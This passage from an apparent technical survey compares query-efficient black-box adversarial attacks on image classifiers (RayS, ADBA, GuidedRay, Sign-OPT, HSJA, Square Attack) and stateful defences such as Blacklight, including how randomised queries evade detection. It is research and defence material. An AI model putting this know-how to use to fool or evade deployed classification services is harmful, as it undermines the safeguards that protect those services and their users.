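Counting each failure as the full 10,000 queries corrects this. The mean over all images is then about 8,900 queries for HSJA and 1,350 for RayS. The corrected mean depends on the budget, since each failure counts as more queries when the budget is larger.

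Even for a single attack, the usual average changes with the budget. DPAttack with DBS took a mean of 23 queries on ResNet-50 with a budget of 50, 131 with a budget of 1,000 and 180 with a budget of 5,000. The mean rose because a larger budget let the attack succeed on harder images, not because the attack became less efficient. Liu and colleagues give the same explanation for why their own averages are sometimes higher than those of an attack that succeeds far less often.

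Success rates at several budgets avoid the problem, because each rate is computed over all images. They also show how many queries the attacker needs to succeed on half of all images, where the total includes those on which the attack eventually fails. On ResNet-50, DPAttack with DBS passes 50% between 20 and 50 queries. ADBA reaches 49.5% at 100 queries, so it needs slightly more than 100 to reach 50%.

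A plain count also gives every query the same weight. *A General Framework for Black-Box Attacks Under Cost Asymmetry* considers attacks in which some queries carry more weight than others, and proposes an alternative to binary search that makes fewer of the high-weight queries. For example, uploads that a service recognises as forbidden might carry more weight because the service suspends an account after a certain number of them.

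The same idea changes the best magnitude for comparing two directions. Suppose a query costs c₁ if it succeeds and c₀ if it fails, and each direction succeeds with probability a in every round, independently of the other. One round costs 2·(a·c₁ + (1 − a)·c₀) on average, and it takes an average of 1/(2a(1 − a)) rounds to separate the pair. Multiplying the two gives an expected cost of

c₁/(1 − a) + c₀/a

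With equal costs of 1, the expected cost of a comparison is lowest at a = ½, where it equals 4, the figure that Wang and colleagues derived for ADBA-md. If a failed query costs nine times as much as a successful one, the minimum moves to a = ¾, so the attacker tests at larger magnitudes, which most directions pass. A comparison then takes 5.3 queries on average instead of four, but its expected cost falls from 20 to 16. A ranking by number of queries would still put a = ½ first, despite its higher expected cost.

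### Defences that recognise similar queries

A stateful defence can end an attack before the attacker's query budget runs out, and selecting among directions produces many of the similar queries that such a defence is designed to detect. In a round of DBS, the attacker sends the same photograph several times with different patterns added. In a boundary search, the attacker sends the same photograph with one pattern at different strengths.

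Liu and colleagues tested attacks on ViT-B-32 behind Blacklight, a defence that stores a short fingerprint of each query and flags any query whose fingerprint overlaps too much with an earlier one. They allowed 100 queries and counted an attack as failed once Blacklight flagged it. Blacklight flagged every RayS and ADBA attack, on average at the fifth query for RayS and the second for ADBA, so neither method succeeded on any image.

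This means ADBA's usable budget ended with its first pair of directions, probably because its first two queries are at magnitude 1, where nothing of the photograph remains. Each query image consists of two large uniform halves, so their fingerprints probably overlap heavily. Using fewer queries per comparison does not help an attack if the defence reacts to the first comparison.

DPAttack did better because some of its attacks finished early. With a fixed block size, it succeeded on 22.0% of images, after 11 queries on average, and Blacklight caught it on the other 78%, at query 16 on average. Without the defence, the same attack succeeds on 44.5% of images within 100 queries, so Blacklight roughly halved its success rate. With DBS, DPAttack succeeded on 24.5% of images against Blacklight. The extra queries for selection therefore did not reduce its success rate, even though each one gave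 Blacklight another chance to find a match.

Blacklight is weaker against attackers who prepare for it. It no longer detected Liu and colleagues' attack when they used randomised queries. *Query Provenance Analysis* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces this kind of weakness to the way such defences judge each query by its single closest match. An attacker who learns the threshold for a match can stay just outside it. Tightening the threshold does not solve the problem, because ordinary customers also sometimes send similar pictures, and the service would reject more of their queries.

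Li and colleagues propose judging the whole sequence of queries instead. Their defence links each new query to the most similar earlier ones and builds graphs from these links. An attack on one photograph typically produces a cluster of queries around a starting point, then moves a step and produces another cluster, whereas ordinary customers' queries form only scattered links. A statistical filter first removes most harmless queries, and a neural network then examines the shape of the remaining graphs. Li and colleagues assume that attackers can switch accounts at almost no cost, so limiting queries per account would not help much.

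Against attacks that adapt to the defence, this method reduced the success rate to 4.08%, compared with 77.63% for Blacklight and 87.72% for PIHA, another defence that compares individual queries. It wrongly flagged 0.04% of harmless queries. Li and colleagues say a successful attack usually takes hundreds to thousands of queries, which gives the defence a long sequence to analyse. An attack that succeeds after 20 queries produces a much shorter sequence, and may end before its graph has a recognisable shape.

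## Targeted attacks, where many directions never reach the target class

The methods described so far choose among directions that all succeed at some magnitude. In a targeted attack, many directions never produce the target label, so their boundary distance is infinite. The attacker therefore has to find a direction that does produce it before looking for the best one.

In a targeted attack, methods that rank candidates can waste all their queries. If none of four candidates reaches the target class, DBS uses 40 queries over ten rounds and then returns one at random. ADBA's untested assumption about the all +1 direction is very unlikely to hold for a chosen class. RayS makes its first checks at the far end of the ray, where the model would have to classify a few blocks of saturated colour as the target class, such as fire engine.

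*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) describes RayS as applicable only to untargeted attacks. When Yuan and colleagues ran RayS on targeted attacks, with up to 10,000 queries for each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, it found no working directions.

### Directions from images of the target class

An attacker can do better by starting from a reference, an image that the model already assigns to the target class. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) uses a reference because random noise almost never changes an image's label to the target class. The straight line from the original image to the reference always reaches the target class, since it ends at the reference.

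Sign directions don't have this guarantee. GuidedRay, the attack by Yuan and colleagues, subtracts the original from the reference and keeps only the sign of each entry. Suppose the original has entries (0.20, 0.60, 0.50) and the reference has (0.90, 0.50, 0.52). The difference is (0.70, −0.10, 0.02), so the sign direction is (+1, −1, +1). Moving along it changes the third entry as much as the first, although the images differ by only 0.02 in the third. No magnitude turns the original into the reference, so the ray may never reach the target class.

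GuidedRay therefore tests many such directions:

1. Pick a reference at random and alter it by adding noise, rotating it, cropping and resizing it, or changing its colours.
2. Subtract the original and keep the signs, which gives the direction d.
3. Query the original once along d, at a magnitude set by the distance between the altered reference and the original.
4. If the model returns the target label, accept d, bisect to find its boundary distance, and improve it with RayS's block flips. Otherwise drop d and return to step 1.

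Yuan and colleagues call the third step the Fast Test. With x for the original and x* for the altered reference, the test magnitude is

r = ‖x* − x‖₂ / √N

where ‖x* − x‖₂ is the Euclidean distance between the two images and N is the number of entries. This is the root-mean-square difference per entry, about 0.41 in the example. The test image is as far from the original as the altered reference is, in Euclidean distance. GuidedRay never queries the altered reference itself, so each candidate takes exactly one query.

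### Working at all and working best

The Fast Test resembles the check in RayS, but RayS uses its check to see whether a candidate beats the current best, which GuidedRay does not yet have at this stage. A direction that passes the Fast Test works, but one that fails might still work at another magnitude.

Consider four invented candidates, each of which works at every magnitude from its boundary distance upward:

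| Candidate | Boundary distance | Test magnitude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 0.31 | fails, dropped |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.28 | fails, dropped |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.30 | succeeds, accepted |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.27 | never tested |

GuidedRay drops candidate 2, although it works, and does not test candidate 4, which is twice as good as candidate 3. It uses three tests and nine halvings to find and measure candidate 3. Testing candidate 4 at 0.24 and then measuring it would take nine more queries and halve the starting magnitude.

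Dropping candidate 2 is reasonable when new candidates are easy to obtain. Measuring it properly would require queries to search over magnitudes, and the attacker can use those queries to test new directions instead. Dropping candidates works badly only if failures tend to repeat, with the next hundred candidates failing for the same reason as the first.

### How much a reference helps

Yuan and colleagues first measured how often a reference gives a working direction. For 5,000 images per dataset, they chose a target class at random and built one direction from an image of that class and another from an image of some other class. They then tested each direction at 200 magnitudes between 0 and 1 and counted it as working if any magnitude produced the target label.

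| Dataset | Reference from another class | Reference from the target class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 21.5% | 38.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 3.6% | 11.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 0.5% | 10.1% |

Using a reference from the target class helps most when there are many classes. It less than doubles the share of directions that reach the target class on CIFAR-10, but multiplies that share by about 19 on ImageNet. Even so, nine in ten ImageNet directions built from a target-class reference never reach the target class at any magnitude tested.

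Starting from one reference, GuidedRay found a working direction for only 42.0% of ImageNet photographs within 10,000 queries. If every candidate had an independent 10.1% chance of working, the attacker would need about ten candidates on average, and a hundred would almost always be enough, so candidates made from the same reference evidently tend to fail together.

### Measuring how varied the candidates are

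To study this, Yuan and colleagues measured how similar the candidates in a set are to one another. Their measure is the average cosine over all pairs of directions. For two sign directions,

cosine = 1 − 2 · (share of entries in which they differ)

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions that differ in half of their entries, so a low average cosine means the set is varied.

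They built a pool of candidates for each CIFAR-10 image by adding noise to one reference, blending it with another image of the target class, or replacing it with another such image. They kept those the model labelled as the target class and grouped them by how many signs in their directions differed from those in the first reference's direction. They ran 100 trials with 200 directions each, again testing the directions at 200 magnitudes.

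| Candidates | Signs changed | Average cosine | Directions that work | Sets with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | – | 0.85 | 18.6% | 72% |
| Similar | 3.1% | 0.91 | 38.1% | 73% |
| Medium | 25.8% | 0.50 | 39.4% | 92% |
| Varied | 42.7% | 0.32 | 40.3% | 98% |

Varied candidates are hardly more likely to work individually than similar ones, but the working ones are spread over more sets. With similar candidates, 38.1% of all directions worked, yet 27% of the sets contained no working direction. An attacker needs only one, so additional working directions in the same set help only by reducing the number of queries needed to find one.

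The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of variety. Noise changes few signs and a different photograph changes many, so the varied group probably contains more candidates from other photographs. Its advantage may come partly from having several references. GuidedRay's results on ImageNet suggest this, since going from one reference to ten raised the share of images with a working direction from 42.0% to 75.1%, while the average cosine fell only from 0.45 to 0.34.

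By the same measure, RayS explores little while it is failing. Until it succeeds, its best direction stays all +1, and each candidate flips one block. Among the first 1,000 candidates, the flipped block covers 1% of the entries on average, which implies an average cosine of about 0.96. Yuan and colleagues measured 0.961 on ImageNet.

RayS also seems to miss directions that work. When Yuan and colleagues scanned all magnitudes on CIFAR-10, 72% of RayS's sets of 200 directions contained at least one that reached the target class. In a real attack of up to 10,000 queries, however, RayS found one for only 41.6% of images. This is probably because it checks directions at the far end of the ray, where a ray that entered the target class earlier may have left it again.

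### Success rates

In the main comparison, GuidedRay and four rivals (HSJA, Sign-OPT, Tangent and Bounce) received the same single reference for each of 1,000 images per dataset, while RayS received none. The perturbation limit was 0.03 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on ImageNet. The table shows the success rates of GuidedRay and the best rival at each budget.

| Dataset | Attack | 500 queries | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
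|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GuidedRay | 14.4% | 31.3% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Best rival | 5.2% | 14.1% | 41.5% | 69.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | GuidedRay | 2.3% | 5.3% | 21.6% | 30.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Best rival | 0.5% | 1.8% | 11.5% | 26.1% |
| ImageNet | GuidedRay | 17.1% | 24.6% | 35.6% | 40.2% |
| ImageNet | Best rival | 15.0% | 18.3% | 27.1% | 35.5% |

At 5,000 queries, GuidedRay had a clear lead over the next-best method on CIFAR-10 and a much smaller one on the other CIFAR dataset and ImageNet. The next-best method was Bounce on both CIFAR datasets and HSJA on ImageNet. GuidedRay's advantage in speed was larger. On ImageNet, it reached a 20% success rate after 641 queries, while HSJA needed 1,557.

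The ImageNet limit of 0.2 is very loose. It allows every entry to change by 51 steps on the scale of 0 to 255, which people would easily see. Chen and Gu used 0.05 for untargeted attacks on the same dataset. The 40.2% rate is therefore not comparable with the CIFAR results or with the untargeted results for ADBA and DPAttack, and it is weak evidence about changes too small to notice.

Extra reference images helped most on ImageNet, where the success rate at 5,000 queries rose from 40.2% with one to 57.9% with three, 71.4% with ten and 77.4% with 30. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 81.0% with one to 91.1% with ten. The competing attacks had only one reference image each, so comparing 77.4% with HSJA's 35.5% would be unfair. Nobody has shown how well HSJA would do if its starting point were chosen from the same 30 images.

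Adversarially trained models remained hard to attack. On CIFAR-10, GuidedRay succeeded on 5.7% of images within 5,000 queries, compared with 1.3% for the best competing attack.

### Which part of GuidedRay does the work

On ImageNet, GuidedRay succeeded on nearly every image for which it found a direction that reached the target class. It found one for 42.0% of images within 10,000 queries and had already succeeded on 40.2% within 5,000. On CIFAR-100, where the limit is much tighter, it found a direction for 41.2% of images but succeeded on only 30.4%.

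Yuan and colleagues also replaced RayS's systematic block flips with flips of random blocks. At 5,000 queries, the success rate fell from 81.0% to 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 30.4% to 23.2% on CIFAR-100. These rates were still far better than RayS's 38.9% and 3.0%, so a good starting direction helps even when the later search is crude.

RayS-T is a variant of RayS that uses the same reference image as GuidedRay. It starts from the sign direction that the reference induces instead of from all +1. On CIFAR-100 it did slightly better than RayS and much worse than GuidedRay, so one guided direction is clearly not enough. Yuan and colleagues credit the rest of GuidedRay's gain to generating and screening varied candidates. But RayS-T also lacks the Fast Test, so if its first direction fails, it presumably keeps testing at the far end of the ray. This comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit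 of varied candidates from that of a better test magnitude.

Changing the colours was the most effective single alteration on all three datasets. It can move large areas of the reference from darker than the original to brighter, which flips many signs at once. Noise mainly flips the signs of entries where the two images were already close. The mixture of all four alterations did best on ImageNet, and Yuan and colleagues made it the default so that the attacker does not have to choose one for each dataset.

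Yuan and colleagues report that the Fast Test accepts 42.7% of unaltered reference directions on CIFAR-10, 37.9% on CIFAR-100 and 47.2% on ImageNet. A direction that passes the test has reached the target class, so a scan of 200 magnitudes should almost always find it too. But the scans found working directions in only 38.7%, 11.9% and 10.1% of cases. Each figure is based on 5,000 pairs, so chance cannot explain the gap on ImageNet.

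The acceptance rate there is also higher than the 42.0% of images for which GuidedRay found any direction in up to 10,000 tests. Yuan and colleagues offer no explanation. The scan clips pixel values to the valid range, but the formula for the Fast Test does not include clipping, so the two experiments may have queried different images. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the acceptance rates are weak evidence that one query is enough to recognise a working direction.

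GuidedRay also has an untargeted version, which tests up to 50 random directions before falling back on the all +1 direction. With 500 queries and a limit of 0.01, it had a success rate of 16.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.7% for RayS. On ImageNet, with a limit of 0.03, the two attacks' success rates never differed by more than 1.2 percentage points. Many directions work when any wrong label counts as a success, so a special search for one gains little.

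### The first success or the best of several

GuidedRay accepts the first direction that works. In *Copy and Paste*, Diehl, Brunner and Knoll (2019) used a similar rule but ranked the candidates first. They cut salient patches, such as an animal's face, out of images of the target class and pasted them onto the original at random sizes and positions. They made 50 such images and queried them in order of distance from the original until the model returned the target label, usually within ten queries.

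Ranking the candidates by distance takes no queries, because the attacker can compute the distances without the model. When the candidates are tried in that order, the first to succeed is the closest one that works. In a targeted attack on ImageNet, the median number of queries fell to 1,541, from 5,485 when the attack started from the closest complete image of the target class. Tuning the later stage reduced it to 1,028. Diehl and colleagues concede that an image visibly containing both a car and a dog should not count as adversarial, and some of their starting images already met the distance limit.

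Other attacks measure several directions and keep the best. *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019) starts untargeted attacks from the best of 100 random directions. For targeted attacks, it calculates the starting direction from 100 training images of the target class.

Reza and colleagues' attack, CGBA, chooses among target-class images with far fewer queries than measuring each one would take. It uses the exact difference between the original image and each target-class image as a direction, rather than only the signs of that difference, so every candidate is certain to reach the target class and the attacker only has to rank them. According to the paper's supplement, CGBA measures the first direction in full and then applies RayS's one-query test to each of the others.

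With one random image, the starting perturbation had a Euclidean length of about 85 and took about 20 queries to find. Choosing among 50 images reduced the length by more than 30 and took about 110 more queries. The formula for candidates in random order predicts 49 tests and about 3.5 further searches. At 20 queries per search, that is roughly 120 extra queries, close to the observed 110.

CGBA-H, the version of the attack designed for targeted use, still had a median perturbation of 56 on ResNet-50 after 1,000 queries when it started from one random image. When Reza and colleagues started it from the best of 50, it converged faster, even counting the extra queries.

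The advantage of starting from a target image close to the original may fade in a long attack. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* found no positive correlation between that distance and the final perturbation after about 100,000 queries. A model can respond very differently to two images whose pixel values are close.

An attacker could combine the two approaches by using the Fast Test until one direction works and then testing further candidates at its boundary distance. Yuan and colleagues did not try this. The combination would probably help little on ImageNet at a limit of 0.2, where nearly every working direction already leads to success. On CIFAR-100, the attack failed on about a quarter of the images with a working direction, partly because the direction-finding test had a larger budget. A closer starting direction might make the attack succeed on some of these images, but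 each failed candidate would use one query.

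## Averaging many directions, and ranking by confidence scores

An attacker who keeps only the best candidate direction discards the results from the others. Those results are also useful, because if a small change to a direction moves the boundary farther away, the opposite change probably brings it closer. A second family of attacks tests many small random changes to the current direction and combines all the results into one new direction.

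OPT's slope estimate is an average of this kind. Cheng and colleagues take it over 20 random patterns u, each scaled by a small number β and added to the current direction d:

slope estimate = average of [ (g(d + βu) − g(d)) / β ] · u

A pattern gets a positive weight if it lengthens the distance and a negative weight if it shortens it, so the attacker moves d in the direction opposite to the estimate. OPT scales each direction to length 1, which makes g a Euclidean distance. Every pattern needs its own local boundary search, so at ten queries per search, one estimate takes about 200 queries. The attacker then needs more queries to decide how far to move.

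### Two hundred tests at one magnitude

Sign-OPT (Cheng et al., 2019) replaces each of these searches with a single query. The attacker already knows g(d), so they query each changed direction at that magnitude. If the query succeeds, the changed direction has a shorter boundary distance and its pattern gets a weight of −1; otherwise, the weight is +1. The attacker adds up the weighted patterns, typically 200 of them, and moves d against the sum.

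This tests every candidate at the same magnitude, like one round of DBS with 200 candidates, except that the candidates that fail (about half) count toward the result instead of being dropped.

An example with two-entry directions shows the benefit of summing. Suppose changing the first entry shortens the boundary distance three times as fast as changing the second. The attacker tests both changes and both succeed, so the labels do not show which is better. The first change has a cosine of 0.95 with the ideal direction and the second has a cosine of 0.32. Picking one at random therefore gives an average cosine of 0.63, while making both changes gives 0.89.

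The advantage grows with the number of patterns. If q patterns are perpendicular to one another and those that failed are reversed, the cosine between their sum and the ideal change is √q times the average cosine of a single pattern. For 200 patterns, this factor is about 14. An attacker who could identify the single best of the 200 would get a cosine only about 3.7 times the average.

The estimate is still poor in absolute terms. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* derives the expected cosine between Sign-OPT's estimate and the true slope. For an image with N entries, it is close to

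√( 2q / (πN) )

With 200 queries, this gives a cosine of 0.20 for a 32-by-32 colour image and 0.029 for a 224-by-224 one. Doubling the cosine takes four times as many queries.

The same reasoning explains why signs use queries more efficiently than exact distances. With 200 queries, OPT measures about 20 patterns and Sign-OPT tests 200. Exact distances along 20 perpendicular patterns give a cosine of about √(20/N), or 0.08 for the small image, compared with Sign-OPT's 0.20. Keeping only the sign reduces the accuracy per pattern by a fifth, but it lets the attacker test ten times as many patterns.

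In tests on 100 ImageNet photographs against ResNet-50, Sign-OPT reduced the Euclidean distance to 2.99 within 30,000 queries, while OPT reduced it to 16.77. With a distance limit of 3.0, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 50% of images and OPT on 14%. At 4,000 queries, however, Sign-OPT had succeeded on only 8%, compared with 12% for Guessing Smart, an attack that draws random steps from a biased distribution.

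Cheng and colleagues also tried a more elaborate way to use the 200 answers, called SVM-OPT. It looks for the shortest vector consistent with all of them, using the calculation behind a support vector machine. It performed about as well as the plain sum, so the information in the answers, rather than the method of combining them, seems to limit performance.

### HopSkipJump's batch around a boundary point

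HSJA, short for HopSkipJumpAttack, sums answers in a similar way but centres the tests elsewhere. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, describe a cycle of four steps:

1. Bisect between the original image and the current adversarial image to find a point on the boundary.
2. Add many small random patterns to that point and query each result once. Add up the patterns that fool the model and subtract those that don't, which gives an estimate of the boundary's normal.
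3. Move along the estimate, halving the step until the new image fools the model.
4. Return to step 1.

Sign-OPT's test images are all the same distance from the original image. HSJA's are all the same distance from the boundary point, so their distances from the original differ slightly. In both attacks, each query shows which side of the boundary a slightly altered candidate is on.

Bisection never ends exactly on the boundary, so one answer is usually more common than the other. HSJA corrects for this by subtracting the average answer from each answer. If 80 of 100 queries succeed, counting successes as +1 and failures as −1 gives an average of 0.6. Each success has a weight of 0.4 and each failure a weight of −1.6, so the rarer answer counts for more.

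If the point is too far from the boundary, every query gives the same answer and the batch is useless. Chen and colleagues therefore set a very fine tolerance for the bisection, which takes 26 halvings for a 224-by-224 image under the Euclidean norm and 35 under the l-infinity norm. Ten are enough for choosing among candidates.

The batch starts at 100 queries and grows with the square root of the step number, so an attacker with 1,000 queries can take only about five steps. On ResNet-50, HSJA's median Euclidean distance was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000, while OPT's medians were 33.60, 13.91 and 5.26. Cheng and colleagues found HSJA and Sign-OPT comparable, with HSJA slightly faster at first and Sign-OPT sometimes ending closer to the image.

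### Adding directions from other models

An attacker may have a surrogate, a model trained for the same task as the target. The attacker can compute the surrogate's gradient without querying the target, and this gradient may point roughly the right way for the target. Prior-OPT, published in 2025, uses such directions alongside Sign-OPT's random patterns.

The difficulty is how much weight to give the surrogate directions. The simpler variant, Prior-Sign-OPT, tests the surrogate's direction once and counts it equally among 200 directions. Equal weights suit random patterns, which are all equally promising, but a good surrogate direction should count for far more. Prior-OPT therefore uses full boundary searches to measure how much the distance changes along each surrogate direction and along the sum of the random patterns, and weights them accordingly. With one surrogate, this adds two searches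 to about 200 single tests.

The formulas in *Boosting Ray Search Procedure* give the following cosines with the true slope, for a 32-by-32 colour image and 200 patterns:

| Surrogate direction's own cosine | Sign-OPT | Prior-Sign-OPT | Prior-OPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.90 |

In the last row, the random patterns outweigh an almost perfect surrogate. A useless surrogate doesn't worsen Prior-OPT's estimate, but the extra searches still use queries.

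That drawback showed in a test on ViT, a vision transformer, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. At 2,000 queries, Prior-OPT had a smaller mean distance than Sign-OPT, 22.7 against 25.3. It had fallen behind by 5,000 queries, and at 10,000 its mean distance was 5.2, against 4.6 for Sign-OPT. Adding a second surrogate, the transformer ConViT, reduced Prior-OPT's final distance to 3.6.

### Adding momentum

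*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses Sign-OPT's tests but changes where the attacker makes them. In its ARS-OPT attack, a momentum vector accumulates earlier slope estimates. At each step, the attacker mixes the current direction with the momentum to get a "lookahead" direction, estimates the slope there, and uses the estimate to update both the current direction and the momentum. PARS-OPT adds surrogate directions to this procedure, and ARS-OPT-S draws its random patterns from a coarse 56-by-56 grid.

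The table gives mean Euclidean distances for untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. The targets are Inception-v4, a convolutional network, and Swin, a transformer.

| Attack | Inception-v4, 2,000 queries | Inception-v4, 10,000 | Swin, 2,000 | Swin, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| ARS-OPT | 46.6 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 7.2 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
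| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 13.4 | 3.1 | 18.0 | 4.9 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

Momentum alone helped on Swin but not on Inception-v4, where ARS-OPT performed worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries onward. The coarse grid made a much larger difference on both models. It reduces the number of dimensions from 268,203 to 9,408 for Inception-v4, and a sum of 200 random patterns covers a small space better than a large one. RayS exploits the same property of images when it flips large blocks.

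Xu and colleagues prove that an idealised version of their attack converges faster than Sign-OPT, but the proof requires g to be smooth and convex, which is not guaranteed for a neural network.

In targeted attacks, momentum helped more and surrogates helped less. After 20,000 queries on Inception-v4, the mean distance was 16.3 for Sign-OPT, 12.7 for ARS-OPT, and 18.0 for Prior-OPT with two surrogates. ARS-OPT-S, which uses no surrogate, had the lowest mean distance, 7.4.

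### When to choose and when to average

Averaging requires many queries up front. Sign-OPT needs 200 queries for its first slope estimate, on top of those used to find a starting direction. By then, DPAttack with DBS has succeeded on 75% of images against ResNet-50, under its own l-infinity limit. With a budget of a few hundred queries, an attacker should choose among good candidates rather than average many directions.

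Choosing among candidates also has an advantage over averaging when the attacker needs a sign direction, because the attacker can then use only the sign of each entry in the slope estimate. If the entries of the estimate and the true slope are both roughly normally distributed, a cosine of 0.029 between the two means that about 51% of the signs are right. Many such steps can add up to a good direction, but slowly, whereas a block flip sets hundreds of signs with one test. Liu and colleagues also say that attacks which recover a gradient struggle in high dimensions, particularly under l-infinity limits, and that this motivated the discrete searches.

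Averaging is the better choice when the attacker has thousands of queries and works under a Euclidean limit. The best direction is then rarely one of the candidates. A weighted sum can point anywhere between them, while selecting a single candidate restricts the attacker to directions that the generator produces. Sign-OPT uses both methods, selecting a starting direction and then averaging.

The published results do not test this advice directly, because the two families mostly report different quantities. RayS, ADBA and DPAttack report success within an l-infinity limit, usually 0.05 on ImageNet. A sign direction at that limit has a Euclidean length of 19.4 for a 224-by-224 image. In the Prior-OPT and ARS-OPT papers, an attack on an image of that size succeeds if the perturbation's Euclidean length is below 12.3, and Sign-OPT's own test used a limit of 3.0. A perturbation within a Euclidean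 limit can still exceed the l-infinity limit, because it can change a few entries by a large amount. The comparisons with Prior-OPT leave out RayS, which supports only l-infinity attacks.

The papers disagree where they report results in the same norm. Chen and Gu reported that HSJA succeeded on 19.9% of images against ResNet-50 at an l-infinity limit of 0.05, with 10,000 queries. In the original HSJA experiments, also on a ResNet-50, the median l-infinity distance was 0.017 after only 5,000 queries, so the attack must have met that limit on more than half of the images. Chance cannot explain a gap this wide, even though the original test used only 100 images from ten classes. The settings or the model weights presumably differed, so RayS's lead over HSJA on ImageNet is less certain than it appears in Chen and Gu's table.

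### What confidence scores change

An attacker who sees confidence scores can rank every candidate with one query each. Take the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The model errs when the margin falls below zero. Suppose the margin is 1 for the original image and falls in a straight line along each of the four directions in the running example. At a magnitude of 0.05, the two kinds of attacker see the following:

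| Direction | Boundary distance | Label at 0.05 | Margin at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.07 | correct | 0.29 |
| B | 0.09 | correct | 0.44 |
| C | 0.11 | correct | 0.55 |
| D | 0.36 | correct | 0.86 |

After four queries, the label-only attacker cannot tell the four directions apart, while the score-based attacker has ranked them all. DBS needed 19 queries to find only the best one.

Real margins don't fall linearly with distance, so ranking directions by their margins at 0.05 may give a different order from ranking them by boundary distance. This rarely matters to a score-based attacker, who can fix the magnitude at the perturbation limit and look for the sign direction with the lowest margin there, without needing to measure a boundary distance.

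### Re-testing only candidates that could still be best

Ranking by score still leaves a problem when the attacker combines many changes. Making the best change may alter the gains from all the others, and retesting them all after each step would take a great many queries.

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) avoids most of these tests with lazy greedy selection, a method from the 1970s. The attacker divides the image into blocks and starts with every block shifted by −ε. The candidates are the blocks it could switch to +ε. It tests each candidate once, records how much the switch raises the model's loss, and sorts the blocks by this gain. After that, it uses each block's old gain as an upper bound on its new one.

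Suppose four blocks have gains of 0.40, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. The attacker switches the first and then re-tests only the second, whose gain has dropped to 0.12. This is still more than 0.10, the largest gain either remaining block could have, so the attacker switches the second block without testing the others. Ordinary greedy selection would have re-tested all three. If the second block's gain had dropped to 0.08, the attacker would have put it back in the queue behind the third, and could still have chosen it later, whereas DBS drops a failed candidate permanently.

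The shortcut is sound only if gains never grow as the attacker makes more changes, a property called submodularity. Moon and colleagues show that attacks on classifiers can violate it. In their two-pixel example, switching the second pixel gains 0.57 on its own but 1.43 after the first pixel has been switched. The old gain is then no longer an upper bound, so the search can miss a good candidate. The harm seems small in practice, since greedy selection reached a loss comparable to that of white-box projected gradient descent on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

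The attack starts with blocks of 32 by 32 pixels and processes them in groups of 64, so it can start making changes before testing every block. After each round of additions, it checks whether switching any block back would help, then splits every block into four. Against Inception-v3 on ImageNet, with a perturbation limit of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries, it succeeded on 98.5% of images with a mean of 722 queries.

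Label-only attacks have since improved on that figure. ADBA needed a mean of 461 queries on Inception-v3 under the same limit and budget, although the two papers used separately trained weights. Choosing directions better has made up for the loss of confidence scores, at least in comparison with the earlier attack.

### Keeping any change that helps

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tests one random change at a time instead of ranking candidates. The attacker picks a random square in the image, sets each colour channel within it to +ε or −ε at random, and makes one query. The attacker keeps the change if the margin is lower than the best so far and discards it otherwise. The squares cover 5% of the image at first and shrink on a fixed schedule.

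Each pairwise comparison under this accept-if-better rule takes only one query, because the attacker has stored the old best score. The closest label-only equivalent, the one-query test in RayS, needs a boundary search after every success.

With the same limit and budget as Moon and colleagues used, Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images against Inception-v3 and took a mean of 197 queries. On ResNet-50 its mean was 73 queries and its median 11, while Chen and Gu reported a mean of 574 for RayS on that network. On VGG-16 the median was one query, so at least half of the successful attacks there used only the starting pattern of vertical stripes and the attacker didn't have to choose a search direction.

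Most of the efficiency comes from how the candidates are constructed. When Andriushchenko and colleagues kept the acceptance rule but scattered the changed pixels at random and drew each sign independently, the mean number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 401. With squares and independent signs, it was 153. They argue that squares suit convolutional networks because a compact patch fills more of the small filters in the first layer than a scattered or elongated one.

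Later attacks have mostly kept greedy or accept-if-better selection but changed the candidates. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) divides the image into regions that follow its content instead of into squares. *GreedyPixel* (2025) combines greedy selection with a priority map to make much finer changes, and claims to be the strongest black-box attack to date. BruSLe, which *Random Logit Scaling* describes as the state of the art for attacks that alter only a few pixels, uses a Bayesian method to learn which pixels to change. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes the basic selection rule as still in common use, and considers score-based attacks generally stronger and harder to defend against than label-only ones.

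Defences can exploit these attacks' reliance on small score differences. If a service multiplies the model's raw scores by a new random positive factor for each query, the top label never changes, but an attacker who sees a lower margin can no longer be sure that a change to the input helped. The attacker can still ignore the scores and go back to comparing labels.

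## When a comparison gives the wrong winner

A label at one magnitude is useful for choosing a direction only if it helps predict the labels at other magnitudes and the model would return the same label if queried again. Either condition can fail, and even when both hold, the direction with the shortest distance to the boundary may be a poor one to improve.

### Rays that work, stop working and work again

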